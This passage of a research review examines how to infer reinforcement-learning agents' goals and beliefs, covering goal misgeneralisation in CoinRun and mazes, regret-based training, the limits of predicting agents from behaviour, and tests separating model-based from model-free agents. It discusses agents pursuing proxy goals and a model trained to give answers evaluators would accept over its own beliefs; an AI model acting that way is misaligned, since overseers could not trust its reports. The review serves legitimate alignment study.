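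They tested this on a grid based on a satellite image. Moves succeeded 80% of the time on open ground but only 30% in forest, so the agent had to weigh short cuts through the trees against longer, safer routes. The method estimated 45 numbers describing the effects of actions and the weights of two features that determined the reward. It predicted new behaviour better than two existing methods, using far fewer demonstrations, and also did better when they applied its estimates to a second image. But the experiments assumed that the agent's beliefs were true, so they showed that joint estimation can reduce the data needed but didn't test whether it can detect a mistaken belief.

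*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains why an agent's mistaken beliefs are hard to detect. If an agent favors an action, it may value the outcome highly or be too optimistic about reaching it. A method that infers both the agent's rewards and its beliefs about dynamics can't separate these explanations unless it constrains one or the other. The Q-learner's scores likewise mix the value of an outcome with the chance of reaching it.

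Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, avoid this by starting with tasks whose goals they know. They find the believed dynamics that best explain how someone performs those tasks, then use them to infer the person's goals in new ones. For each known task i, with reward Rᵢ, the scores must satisfy:

Qᵢ(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [ Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γVᵢ(s′) ]

Vᵢ is the value of the next state for an agent that chooses noisily. Each task has its own scores, but all tasks share the same believed dynamics, T.

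One known task isn't enough to identify an agent's beliefs. If the observer only sees the agent trying to reach cell 5, its presses of A are consistent with a belief that A moves it straight to cell 5 from any cell. That belief wouldn't explain why the same agent presses A in cell 3 when its task is to reach cell 4, so observing additional tasks can rule it out.

The researchers first simulated users on a 7 × 7 grid who had the four direction buttons mixed up. With 1,000 demonstrations per task, the method recovered the users' beliefs more accurately as the number of tasks increased. It did better when the mix-up was the same everywhere than when it varied from square to square. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that users know what each button does, inferred the wrong rewards on its own but accurate ones when given the recovered beliefs. A version of Herman and colleagues'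 method, which estimated rewards and beliefs together, did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The method compared 100 versions of the game's physics and found that people played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. Each time a player pressed a button, a program chose the action that would actually produce the effect the player seemed to expect. With this help, players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less (p < 0.0001 for both). Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7.

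This is good evidence that the method can help people do what they intend, but weaker evidence that the players had false beliefs about the physics. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have understood the game but been too slow to plan for it. The help also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, and the study didn't compare the help with simply slowing the game down.

The method would also work on a model-free agent that can pursue several goals. It would return the dynamics that best explain the agent's choices, but it couldn't show that the agent uses those dynamics to choose. The method can't be applied to the corridor Q-learner because that agent has only one task.

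### False beliefs in agents trained without a model

In the Sally-Anne test, a child sees Sally put away a marble and leave the room. Anne then moves the marble, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) adapted the test for a neural network that learned to predict other agents by watching them. These agents moved around a grid and could see only a 5 × 5 area around themselves. Each had to visit a particular square before collecting its favourite object. When it reached that square, the objects sometimes swapped places, possibly out of its sight.

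The network trained on 40 agents and then had to predict the behaviour of 40 new ones. Its input included the whole grid, yet it correctly predicted that an agent would head back to where its favourite object had been if a swap moved the object out of the agent's view. It made similar predictions even when its training had included no swaps. It was imprecise about how far agents could see, and it overestimated how much distant swaps would affect them.

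This early experiment matters because its agents learned by a model-free method. Their failure to react to an unseen swap is weak evidence of belief, since no agent can react to a change it can't detect. Their return to the object's old location is better evidence, because the object was out of sight and its position varied between grids, so they must have stored something about where it was. That stored information guided their actions and could be wrong, as a belief can.

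To train the observing network to report an agent's beliefs explicitly, Rabinowitz and colleagues needed examples labelled with those beliefs. They got the labels by training the agents to state where they thought each object was, but doubted that this would scale to realistic settings. The statements didn't affect the agents' moves, although both drew on the same memory. The statements also covered only the objects' locations, and an agent can remember a wrong location without having any expectation about what pressing "left" will do.

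## Whether the training environment fixes the goal

Ashton and Franklin would have a court judge a model-free agent's intent by the environment where it learned. This only works if that environment fits one goal better than the others. If a Q-learner trained in many corridors, all with the exit at the right-hand end, "reach the exit" and "move right" would require the same action at every step, so nobody could choose between them from the training record. The two goals would require different actions only in a corridor with the exit somewhere else.

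Researchers use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. One of them used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Touching the coin ends the episode and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agents were neural networks that learned from screen pixels by a model-free method.

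The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have influenced it slightly. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents missed it much less often, and more randomisation reduced the misses further. The reward function was correct, since it rewarded the agent only for getting the coin.

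"Run to the end" is ambiguous, because the agent might have wanted to move right or to reach the wall. To find out which, the researchers made the end wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time went through and kept moving right.

The agent had an actor that chose its actions and a critic that estimated future reward and helped to train the actor. Because the critic is a value function, an observer might hope to read the agent's goal from it. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no significant difference. In levels with a passable wall, the estimates peaked just to the left of the wall, where the coin used to be. An observer would infer from the critic that the agent wanted to be at the wall, but from the actor's behaviour that it wanted to move right. Yau and colleagues worried that values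 don't specify an outcome, but here the values did favour a place, even though the agent ran past it.

Langosco and colleagues found similar problems in mazes. An agent trained with cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, chose a yellow gem over a red diagonal line 89% of the time (n = 102). Its training did not determine which choice was right, because the rewarded object had always been both yellow and a line.

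In a third game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the proportions, half the keys were useless. But the agent had learned to collect keys even when it didn't need them, and it usually picked up all of them before it opened the last chests.

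An agent can also fail in a new environment without appearing to have a different goal. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes an agent that easily beat its opponent at Pong, a simple table tennis game, but couldn't return the ball once the researchers hid the opponent. The opponent's height had a 99.6% correlation with the ball's, so the agent had probably learned to rely on the opponent's position. Langosco and colleagues use Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices to separate this kind of failure from the pursuit of a different goal. In a small grid, a policy that kept going to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being an agent, compared with 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random when it started elsewhere.

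A world model wouldn't prevent goal misgeneralisation. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a planner that has learned a biased estimate of what is rewarding. A better transition model would make this planner more competent in new surroundings, which could make the misgeneralisation worse because the planner would pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

### Levels that separate two goals

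The 2% result suggests the training environment could fix the goal if it included enough of the right situations. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) work out how many are enough. They compare the true goal, such as reaching the cheese, with a proxy, such as reaching the corner. A level is "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. It is "distinguishing" if some policy that is best for the proxy scores more than a chosen amount, C, below the best possible score for the true goal.

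Training rarely finds a perfect policy, so suppose it accepts any policy whose average score is within ε of the best, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers prove that if the share of distinguishing levels in training is at most ε, some acceptable policy pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment. For example, let ε be 0.02 and C be 0.5, and suppose 1% of the training levels and 90% of the deployment levels are distinguishing. An agent could then pass training and still score more than 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 below the best possible in deployment. The proof shows only that such a policy exists. Whether training finds it depends on what the network learns most easily.

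One remedy is to train the agent on the levels where it has the most "regret", the difference between its score and the best possible score. If the agent heads for the corner where the cheese usually is and ignores the cheese itself, a program that searches for high-regret levels will move the cheese away from the corner. A policy that comes within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret also comes within ε of the best possible score on any mixture of the available levels. In grid-world experiments, ordinary training on random levels led to goal misgeneralisation. Regret-based training made it less frequent but didn't eliminate it.

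This approach needs trainers who can build distinguishing levels and give the correct reward in them, which isn't always possible. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider how to train an AI to report its beliefs honestly. In their example, developers train a system to answer questions about the weather. They can check its answers about temperature, rainfall and wind, but not about sunshine. The goals "report what you believe" and "give the answer that the evaluators would mark as true" earn the same rewards as long as the evaluators are right, and the questions that would separate them are the ones the developers can't mark. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct.

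### The order of training

Many agents learn in more than one environment, which makes "the training environment" harder to define. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find a particular object in a maze, such as a red cross. Some agents had one stage of training, and others had a second stage with a different object. They then tested each of the 108 agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They did this 100 times for each of 276 pairs of objects. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that no agent had trained on (one new colour and two new shapes).

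These agents had never had to choose between two objects, so their training hadn't rewarded any particular preference. Even so, their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent's chance of preferring one object to another depended only on the difference between the two objects' scores. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the data, and these scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

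The agents mostly generalised by shape rather than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent followed colour, preferring the yellow gem to the red line. The two experiments used different objects, so they don't contradict each other, but they suggest that the feature an agent learns to pursue depends on which features the network learns easily as well as on the training task.

The agent kept its preferences from the first stage after the second, even for features that the second stage never rewarded. If both goals shared a feature, such as their shape, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. Reversing the stages could therefore change the agent's final preferences significantly. Someone with perfect simulators of both stages who didn't know their order might be unable to work out what the agent preferred.

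Brown and Young also tried to predict preferences from the training history alone. Their method represents an agent by a few hidden quantities and simulates how each stage of training would change them. Its predictions were accurate, including for types of training it hadn't been fitted to. This somewhat supports Ashton and Franklin, because it suggests that an observer can learn a lot about an agent's goal from its history. But the observer would need the whole history, and experiments on similar agents to show which goals such histories usually produce.

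### Two models of the same patients

An observer who knows an agent's goal may still not know what the agent would do to achieve it in a new environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study this problem for an agent that chooses the action with the highest expected utility under its internal causal model. The observer sees the agent's decisions, the circumstances and the resulting utility, but not its causal model.

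They call an agent "grounded" in an environment if its model gives the right probabilities for what follows each decision there:

P̂(V | do(d)) = P(V | do(d)) for every decision d

V stands for all the variables, do(d) means the agent takes decision d, and the hat marks the agent's own model. In a new environment, the observer can rule out a decision if it would be worse than some alternative under every internal model that fits the data. The agent is "weakly predictable" there if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and "strongly predictable" if she can rule out all but one.

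In their main example, a medical AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Blood pressure, which is either 0 or 1, also affects whether a patient recovers. There are five equally common types of patient, but the observer sees only blood pressures and recoveries, not types. After training, doctors want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that fixes everyone's blood pressure at 1. Two internal models agree perfectly about the training patients but not about these new ones:

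| Type | Blood pressure in training | Recovers in training with | With pressure fixed at 1, model 1 predicts recovery with | With pressure fixed at 1, model 2 predicts recovery with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 |
| 2 | 0 | Treatment 1 | Neither | Treatment 0 |
| 3 | 0 | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |

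Types 1 and 4 already had a blood pressure of 1, so the second drug changes nothing and both models predict the same outcomes for them. The other three types had a blood pressure of 0, and nobody has seen how they respond at 1. Under model 1, treatment 1 would cure 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 would cure 20%. Under model 2, treatment 1 would cure 40% and treatment 0 would cure 80%. An AI that wants patients to recover would choose treatment 1 if it had learned model 1, and treatment 0 if it had learned model 2.

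The observer can still set limits on how much the AI might prefer each treatment. Among types 1 and 4, treatment 1 cures one more type than treatment 0, an advantage of 0.2. In the worst case for treatment 1, the AI believes that treatment 0 would cure all three other types and treatment 1 would cure none, a disadvantage of 0.6. The lower bound on the advantage the AI expects from treatment 1 is therefore 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. The same calculation for treatment 0 gives −0.2 − 0.6 = −0.8. To rule out a treatment, the observer needs the other one to have a lower bound above zero. Neither does, so she can't rule out either.

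Predictions are easier when the new conditions were common in training, because fewer patients are unknown, and harder when the observer's assumptions are less certain. If the AI's probabilities may differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 (in total variation distance), the bounds fall to −0.55 and −0.88.

Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has learned a proxy for recovery, as the CoinRun agent learned a proxy for the coin. Suppose the observer knows only that when a patient recovers, the proxy also counts the patient as healthy at least 90% of the time. The bounds are then −0.64 and −0.82. If she knows nothing about how the proxy relates to recovery, both bounds are −1, so she can infer nothing from the AI's behaviour about what it would choose.

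### What more information can settle

If doctors tell the AI only that something about blood pressure has changed, then by Theorem 3 the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever behaviour she has seen. The AI might imagine a change that makes treatment 1 always work and treatment 0 never work, or the reverse, and both possibilities fit all the data. Similarly, if an engineer tells the corridor planner only that the wiring in cell 3 is different, its choice there depends on what it guesses about the new wiring, and its past presses don't reveal that guess.

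Some information about the change can tighten a bound. If the AI and the observer both know that 90% of the new patients have a blood pressure of 1, compared with 40% in training, the lower bound for treatment 1 rises from −1 to about −0.55. The bound for treatment 0 stays at −1.

Training in several environments also narrows the possibilities. Suppose the new environment fixes both blood pressure and diet at 1. In ordinary training, 40% of patients have a blood pressure of 1 and half of those also have a diet of 1, so the observer has seen the relevant conditions in only 20% of patients. If the AI also trained on a trial in which everyone followed that diet, and the diet didn't affect blood pressure, the trial provides relevant data on 40%. The unknown share falls from 80% to 60%, and the worst case improves accordingly. Bellot and colleagues prove that the bounds from several environments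 are at least as informative as those from one, provided the AI is grounded in all of them.

Amin and Singh's observer also uses several environments, but to find an unknown reward, whereas Bellot and colleagues' observer knows the reward and is uncertain about the agent's beliefs. In CoinRun, more varied training changed the goal that the agent learned.

No amount of observed behaviour can settle one of their questions, which is whether an agent "intends" to be fair. They count an agent as intending to be fair if, according to its own model, its decision would have had the same expected utility for a person who had belonged to a different group. Theorem 5 gives the range for this difference:

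−E[Y] ≤ difference ≤ 1 − E[Y]

E[Y] is the observed average utility, between 0 and 1, for people in the original group in the same circumstances and with the same decision. Nobody can observe how the same people would have fared as members of the other group, so the agent's model could contain any average from 0 to 1 for that case. If the observed average is 0.7, the difference could be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3. The range always includes zero, so an observer can never conclude that the agent intends to be unfair. Its width is always 1, so she can never conclude that the agent is close to being fair either.

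This definition of intent is odd, however, because it concerns what the agent believes would have happened, and, as with Bratman's pilots, expecting a result is not the same as intending it. The theorem therefore shows that an observer can't infer the agent's belief about fairness from its behaviour. To tell whether the agent aimed to be unfair, the observer would need to know this belief and more.

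### If the agent has no world model

All these results assume that a causal model can represent how the agent decides in both old and new environments. Bellot and colleagues don't claim that the agent literally contains such a model, but they acknowledge that the assumption requires a degree of rationality and consistency that some systems may lack.

Suppose the medical AI is a Q-learner that sees each patient's blood pressure. Its table has one row for pressure 0 and one for pressure 1. In the row for pressure 1, treatment 1 scores 1, because it cured both types of patient, and treatment 0 scores 0.5. When patients who take the second drug arrive, the Q-learner looks up the same row and chooses treatment 1. An observer who has the table can predict this with certainty, though she couldn't predict the choice of a planner with an unknown model. Theorem 3 doesn't apply to the Q-learner either,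 because telling it about a change has no effect on its table.

She still can't predict whether the patients will recover. If model 2 describes the real world, treatment 1 will cure only 40% of them. She also can't explain the choice by saying that the Q-learner believes in model 1. Both models produce the same training data, so it would have the same table if model 2 were true.

An observer who has seen only a model-free agent's behaviour is worse off. Bellot and colleagues rule out a decision when a better one exists under every model the agent might have, but this is a reason to expect the agent to avoid that decision only if it uses such a model to choose. A neural network without one could respond to an unfamiliar screen in almost any way. An observer could not have proved from the CoinRun agent's behaviour in training whether it would run past the coin.

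### The reward, the new behaviour, or neither

It is hard to believe that an agent's goal is always whatever its training rewarded. On that view, the CoinRun agent wants the coin and is bad at getting it, yet the agent skilfully avoids every obstacle and then runs past a coin within reach. Langosco and colleagues compare such agents to humans, who evolved under selection for leaving descendants but often care more about food or love. We wouldn't say, for example, that people order rich desserts in order to have more children. Defining the goal by the training reward does have the advantage that engineers can look up the reward function and later tests can't change it.

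Judging an agent's goal by its reward also gives different goals to identical agents, like the Q-learners that trained with an exit and with a bell. If a second team had rewarded reaching the end of the level and used the coin only as decoration, its training could have produced the same network. The simulator's code would show which team had rewarded the coin, while a log of the training would fit either goal. But the code adds information only about levels that the agent never played, so that information can't have affected what the agent learned.

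The goal might instead be whatever the policy pursues in new settings. A network that no longer learns is the same before and after a test, so the test reveals a disposition the network already had. The CoinRun agent was therefore disposed to run past a misplaced coin when its training ended, even though no one had seen it do so. This definition suits a court better than one based on the reward, because a court wants to know about the agent's state when the agent acted.

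But the answer depends on which tests people run. Without the passable wall, "go to the wall" would have explained the CoinRun agent's behaviour as well as "move right" did. New behaviour can also reflect beliefs. Two medical AIs that both want their patients to recover might choose different treatments because they have different beliefs about which will work.

The last possibility is that the goal is undetermined, which could mean two things. A planner may have a definite goal and model that the observer doesn't know but could learn more about by inspecting the planner. For a model-free agent, there may be nothing further to find. If there were no setting in which the CoinRun agent would treat the coin and the end of the level differently, no hidden fact would make one of them its real goal.

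The tests showed that the agent did treat them differently, so its goal was determined in that respect. Behaviour in new settings is the best evidence of what a model-free agent is pursuing, if the behaviour is consistent and the observer limits her claim to the kinds of setting she has tested. The reward is better evidence of what the engineers wanted. If an agent's harmful act always coincided with its reward during training, even a complete training record can't show whether it was pursuing the harm or the reward. Investigators would have to test the agent in settings where one occurs without the other.

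## Telling model-based from model-free agents by tests and by inspection

If intent depends on whether an agent predicts what its actions will cause, we need a way to tell whether it does. The corridor's Q-learner and planner press the same buttons on the way to the exit, so watching them walk there doesn't distinguish them. Psychologists faced this problem with rats long before it arose with software. They changed something that should affect only an animal that makes predictions, then watched what the animal did before it could learn from the results of new presses.

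### Spoiling the food

*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes the standard test, outcome devaluation. An animal learns to press one lever for pellets of one flavour and a second lever for pellets of another. The experimenter then spoils one flavour, for example by pairing it with illness somewhere away from the levers. When the animal returns, neither lever delivers pellets, because even a habit-driven animal could learn from a few bad ones. If it presses because it expects a particular flavour, it should now prefer the lever for the unspoiled one. If it presses out of habit, it should show no preference, because both levers have equally good records. Comparing two levers rules out a general loss of appetite as the explanation.

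In 1982, Adams reported that extended training made rats' lever-pressing insensitive to devaluation. Akam and colleagues summarise later research as showing that learned actions start out sensitive to devaluation and can become insensitive with enough training of the right kind. The same rat can therefore press the same lever to get the food early in training and out of habit later.

Brain lesions suggest that the rat keeps one ability when it gains the other. As Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) explain in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, damage to one circuit through the striatum, a region deep in the brain, stops rats adjusting to devaluation. Damage to a neighbouring circuit leaves them able to adjust even after overtraining. If so, "model-based" is a better description of how a rat produced a particular lever press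 than of the rat as a whole.

An engineer could run a similar test in the corridor. She puts each agent straight into cell 5, where it receives a reward of −1 for arriving instead of +1, and then returns it to cell 1. The planner changes the value of cell 5 on its map and will no longer press A in cell 4. The Q-learner walks to the exit as before, because its table has no row for cell 5 and the visit gave it nothing to update. It lowers its score for A in cell 4 only after pressing A there and receiving the −1, so the test depends on its first walk after the visit.

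### Changing what an action does

In contingency degradation, the experimenter keeps the food the same but changes what pressing achieves, for example by giving food just as often when the animal doesn't press. An animal that presses because it believes pressing brings food should press less. The earlier rewiring of cell 4 was a test of this kind, which the planner passed and the fixed Q-learner failed.

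The test is harder if the change is in a different cell from the choice. Suppose the engineer rewires B in cell 1 so that it leads straight to the exit, which gives a reward of 1 again. She lets each agent try B there, then moves the agent to cell 2. The planner can now get out by pressing B twice, which is worth 0.9, whereas pressing A three times is worth 0.81, so it presses B. The Q-learner has learned that B in cell 1 is worth 1, but its scores for cell 2 are still 0.81 for A and 0.6561 for B, so it presses A.

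Russek and colleagues stress that this is not a difference in learning speed. However fast a model-free agent learns, it generally has to travel from the start, where it is tested, to the place that changed before its choice at the start can improve. A model-based agent only needs to learn about the change.

### Passing one test and failing the other

The successor representation, a record of the visits an agent expects to make after each action, complicates this division. Yau and colleagues' belief map was such a record, but their agent chose by its scores and did not use the map. Suppose a third agent does choose by its record, multiplying the visits it expects after each press by the current rewards, and an engineer has added an entry for arriving in cell 5.

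In cell 3, that entry is 0.9 for A and 0.729 for B. When the reward for arriving changes to −1, the products become −0.9 and −0.729, so the agent presses B, and it does the same in every other cell. It passes the devaluation test without having walked to the exit and received the new reward. But it fails the rewired-button test, because trying B in cell 1 corrects only the row for that press, and the row for B in cell 2 still describes the longer route.

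| Change | Q-learner | Successor agent | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving in cell 5 costs 1 | Walks to the exit | Presses B everywhere | Refuses to press A in cell 4 |
| B in cell 1 leads to the exit | Presses A in cell 2 | Presses A in cell 2 | Presses B in cell 2 |

Russek and colleagues found the same split in simulated versions of mazes that the psychologist Edward Tolman used with rats. After one successor agent had explored a maze at random, the experimenters put it in a square with a reward. Back at the start, it took the shortest path to the reward on its first attempt. In another maze, the experimenters repeatedly put the agent next to a new barrier until it learned that it couldn't get past. Back at the start, it still headed for the barrier, because only the row for the square next to the barrier had changed. No settings let it pass this detour test.

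Some early research suggests that animals can take such detours, so Russek and colleagues doubt that this record alone explains all animal behavior. They propose variants that rebuild the record from a one-step model before each choice, or update it by replaying past experience. But passing one test and failing the other wouldn't prove that an animal or person uses a successor representation. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* also simulates a planner that learns about new transitions more slowly than about new rewards, which would make it worse at detours too.

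The successor agent makes it harder to settle questions of intent by asking whether an agent is model-based or model-free. It keeps its expectations separate from its rewards and uses those expectations to choose, which the Q-learner can't do. It meets Heyes and Dickinson's desire criterion. Whether it meets their belief criterion depends on how much it has to know about what its action does. It expects B in cell 2 to lead eventually to the exit, but it can't combine that expectation with what it has just learned about cell 1. Russek and colleagues say that learning the record without a one-step model is arguably not model-free, since the record is a kind of long-run transition model.

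### Common and rare transitions

Devaluation gives an experimenter only one chance to test each animal, before new experience spoils the test. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task that repeats the test on every trial. A person chooses between two symbols, which lead to one of two coloured screens. One symbol leads to the first screen 70% of the time and the second 30% of the time, and the other symbol does the reverse. On each screen, the person chooses again between two options that may pay money. The chances of payment drift slowly, so the person has to keep learning.

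Suppose someone picks the left symbol, which leads to a green screen 70% of the time and a blue one otherwise. This time it leads to blue, and she wins money there. A model-free learner becomes more likely to pick left again, because picking left ended in a reward. A model-based learner becomes more likely to pick right, because right leads to blue 70% of the time. If the win raises the value of the blue screen from 0.5 to 0.6 and the green screen stays at 0.5, right is now worth 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57, and left is worth 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.53.

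| Last trial | Model-free learner tends to | Model-based learner tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare transition, reward | Repeat | Switch |
| Common transition, no reward | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switch | Repeat |

Seventeen people each did about 200 trials, and their choices matched those of neither a purely model-free nor a purely model-based learner. A reward made them more likely to repeat their choice (p < 10⁻⁸), as it would for a model-free learner, but the effect also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare (p < 5 × 10⁻⁵), as it would for a model-based one. Daw and colleagues then fitted a hybrid that takes a weighted sum of the values from both kinds of learning. The median weights were 61% model-free and 39% model-based.

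The participants did the task in a brain scanner. On the standard theory, activity in the ventral striatum reflects a model-free prediction error, the term in brackets in the Q-learning update. Daw and colleagues expected that signal even in people whose choices showed planning. Instead, the activity reflected both model-free and model-based predictions, in proportions that matched each person's choices. They took this as a challenge to the idea of a separate model-free learner in the brain. A person's choice may therefore have no purely model-free part that a court could set aside as unintended.

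### Habits that look like plans

Akam and colleagues showed that a model-free agent can produce the planner's pattern in this task. Their first concern, though, was that planning earns almost no extra reward. In simulations of the original task, the best planner won on 55.7% of trials, a simple model-free agent on 55.8%, and an agent that chose at random on 50%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reports the same lack of advantage. An animal would have little reason to plan, so Akam and colleagues simplified the task. Common transitions happened 80% of the time, and each second state offered just one action, which was rewarded 80% of the time in one state and 20% in the other. The good and bad states swapped from time to time. In this version, the planner won on 64.9% of trials and the simple agent on 59.4%.

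The simpler task made the usual analysis misleading. The plain model-free agent seemed to distinguish common from rare transitions, although its updates ignored the difference. When it scored one action much higher, that action was usually the right one, and the right action leads more often to a common transition with a reward. The agent then repeated the action largely because it already preferred it. Adding a term to the analysis for whether each choice was correct removed the false signal.

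A second model-free agent was harder to distinguish from the planner. It treated the end of the previous trial as a cue, and learned separate scores for A and B after each of four events (a reward or no reward, in state *a* or state *b*). It learned fixed rules, such as choosing A after a reward in *a* and B after no reward in *a*. These rules work because a reward in *a* suggests that *a* is currently the good state. They also reproduce the planner's column in the table above, even with the corrected analysis, although the agent's scores don't record that A usually leads to *a*.

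Looking at earlier trials did distinguish this agent from a planner, because only the last trial affected its choices. Earlier trials also affect a planner's choices, though their influence gradually fades. Another agent kept a running estimate of which state was good and applied a fixed rule to that estimate. Its choices were very similar to the planner's, and it won about as often. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart only by fitting a full description of each to the data. This method, like Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices, works only if the researcher has thought of the right alternative.

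Changing the transitions would be a more direct test. If A started to lead mostly to *b*, the planner would change its choices as soon as it learned the new odds, while the cue-follower would keep to its old rules until they had failed often enough.

### Plans that look like habits

Model-based agents can also be mistaken for model-free ones. *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Hare and Feher da Silva, 2020) found that people who got more detailed instructions made mainly model-based choices, with little if any simple model-free influence. An earlier poster, *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018), describes two versions of the task with a story that explained the rare transitions. The magic carpet version had 21 participants and the spaceship version had 24.

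They argue that someone who plans with a wrong model of the task can look like a mixture of planner and habit-follower, and that many participants do misunderstand the task. In one simulation, Akam and colleagues gave a planner the false impression that the transitions keep changing, so it relied mostly on the latest one. If such a planner picks left, lands on the blue screen, which rarely follows left, and wins, it concludes that left now leads to blue and picks left again. A model-free learner would also pick left again, but the planner does so because of a mistaken prediction.

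Clear instructions may not remove every trace of model-free learning. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* reanalyses data from a later story-based version, in which people were told that the options' positions on the screen didn't matter. They were still more likely to pick an option if it appeared in the same position as the one that had just been rewarded.

People can also know how a task works and not choose accordingly. *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2020) reports evidence of this from participants' computer mouse movements. A test based on choices alone would miss this knowledge. So a person who chose out of habit may still have known what would happen, which would matter to a prosecutor.

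### Plans inside a Sokoban player

All these tests rely on a change that the agent's habits can't take into account. Such a change is easy to arrange for a Q-learner that observes only the number of its cell. But a network that observes the whole board detects a new wall immediately, and its response might come from planning or from a habit that covers boards with walls in that position. The more an agent observes, the less its behaviour after a change reveals about how it chose, and the stronger the case for inspecting its internals.

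Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019 Guez and co-authors introduced a model-free network for such games that performs several rounds of internal computation before each move. It played very well, and even better when given extra time to compute. This behaviour suggested planning, but clever rules of thumb might also have produced it.

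Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network of this design and looked for plans inside it. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step there and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square and in which direction. The probes were far more accurate when given the network's activity than when given the board itself. The smallest probes had only 160 adjustable numbers each, too few to solve the puzzle on their own.

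Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes develop over the first moves of a game. The network extended several routes at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It sometimes dropped a short, blocked route and found a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 more rounds of computation, the routes predicted its eventual actions more accurately.

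A probe can find information that the network never uses, so they also changed the routes. They designed puzzles with a short and a long solution, and added to the network's activity the pattern for "never" along the short one and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the puzzle the long way. They did this on 200 puzzles of each type, for each of the network's three layers:

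| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the agent's route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Same, with random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Change a box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Same, with random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The gap is large, especially in the last layer, although the random patterns worked surprisingly often in some cases and their results varied a lot from pattern to pattern. The agent also began to benefit from extra computing time at about the point in training when the probes could read its routes well.

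This is the best evidence so far against treating "model-free" as a synonym for "makes no predictions". Nobody gave the network a world model or trained it to predict anything about boxes, yet it learned to represent where boxes would go, and those representations guided its moves. It therefore meets the weakened form of the requirement for an internal model. But Bush and colleagues don't claim to have found a general transition model. They define planning as forming plans, evaluating them by their predicted consequences, and choosing actions on that basis, regardless of how the agent makes the predictions. Their evidence that the network evaluates its plans consists mostly of examples. The network's memory also has the same 8 × 8 layout as the board, which may make such plans easier for the network to learn and for researchers to find. Bush and colleagues saw signs of planning in another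 type of network and another game, but leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### A language model on a grid

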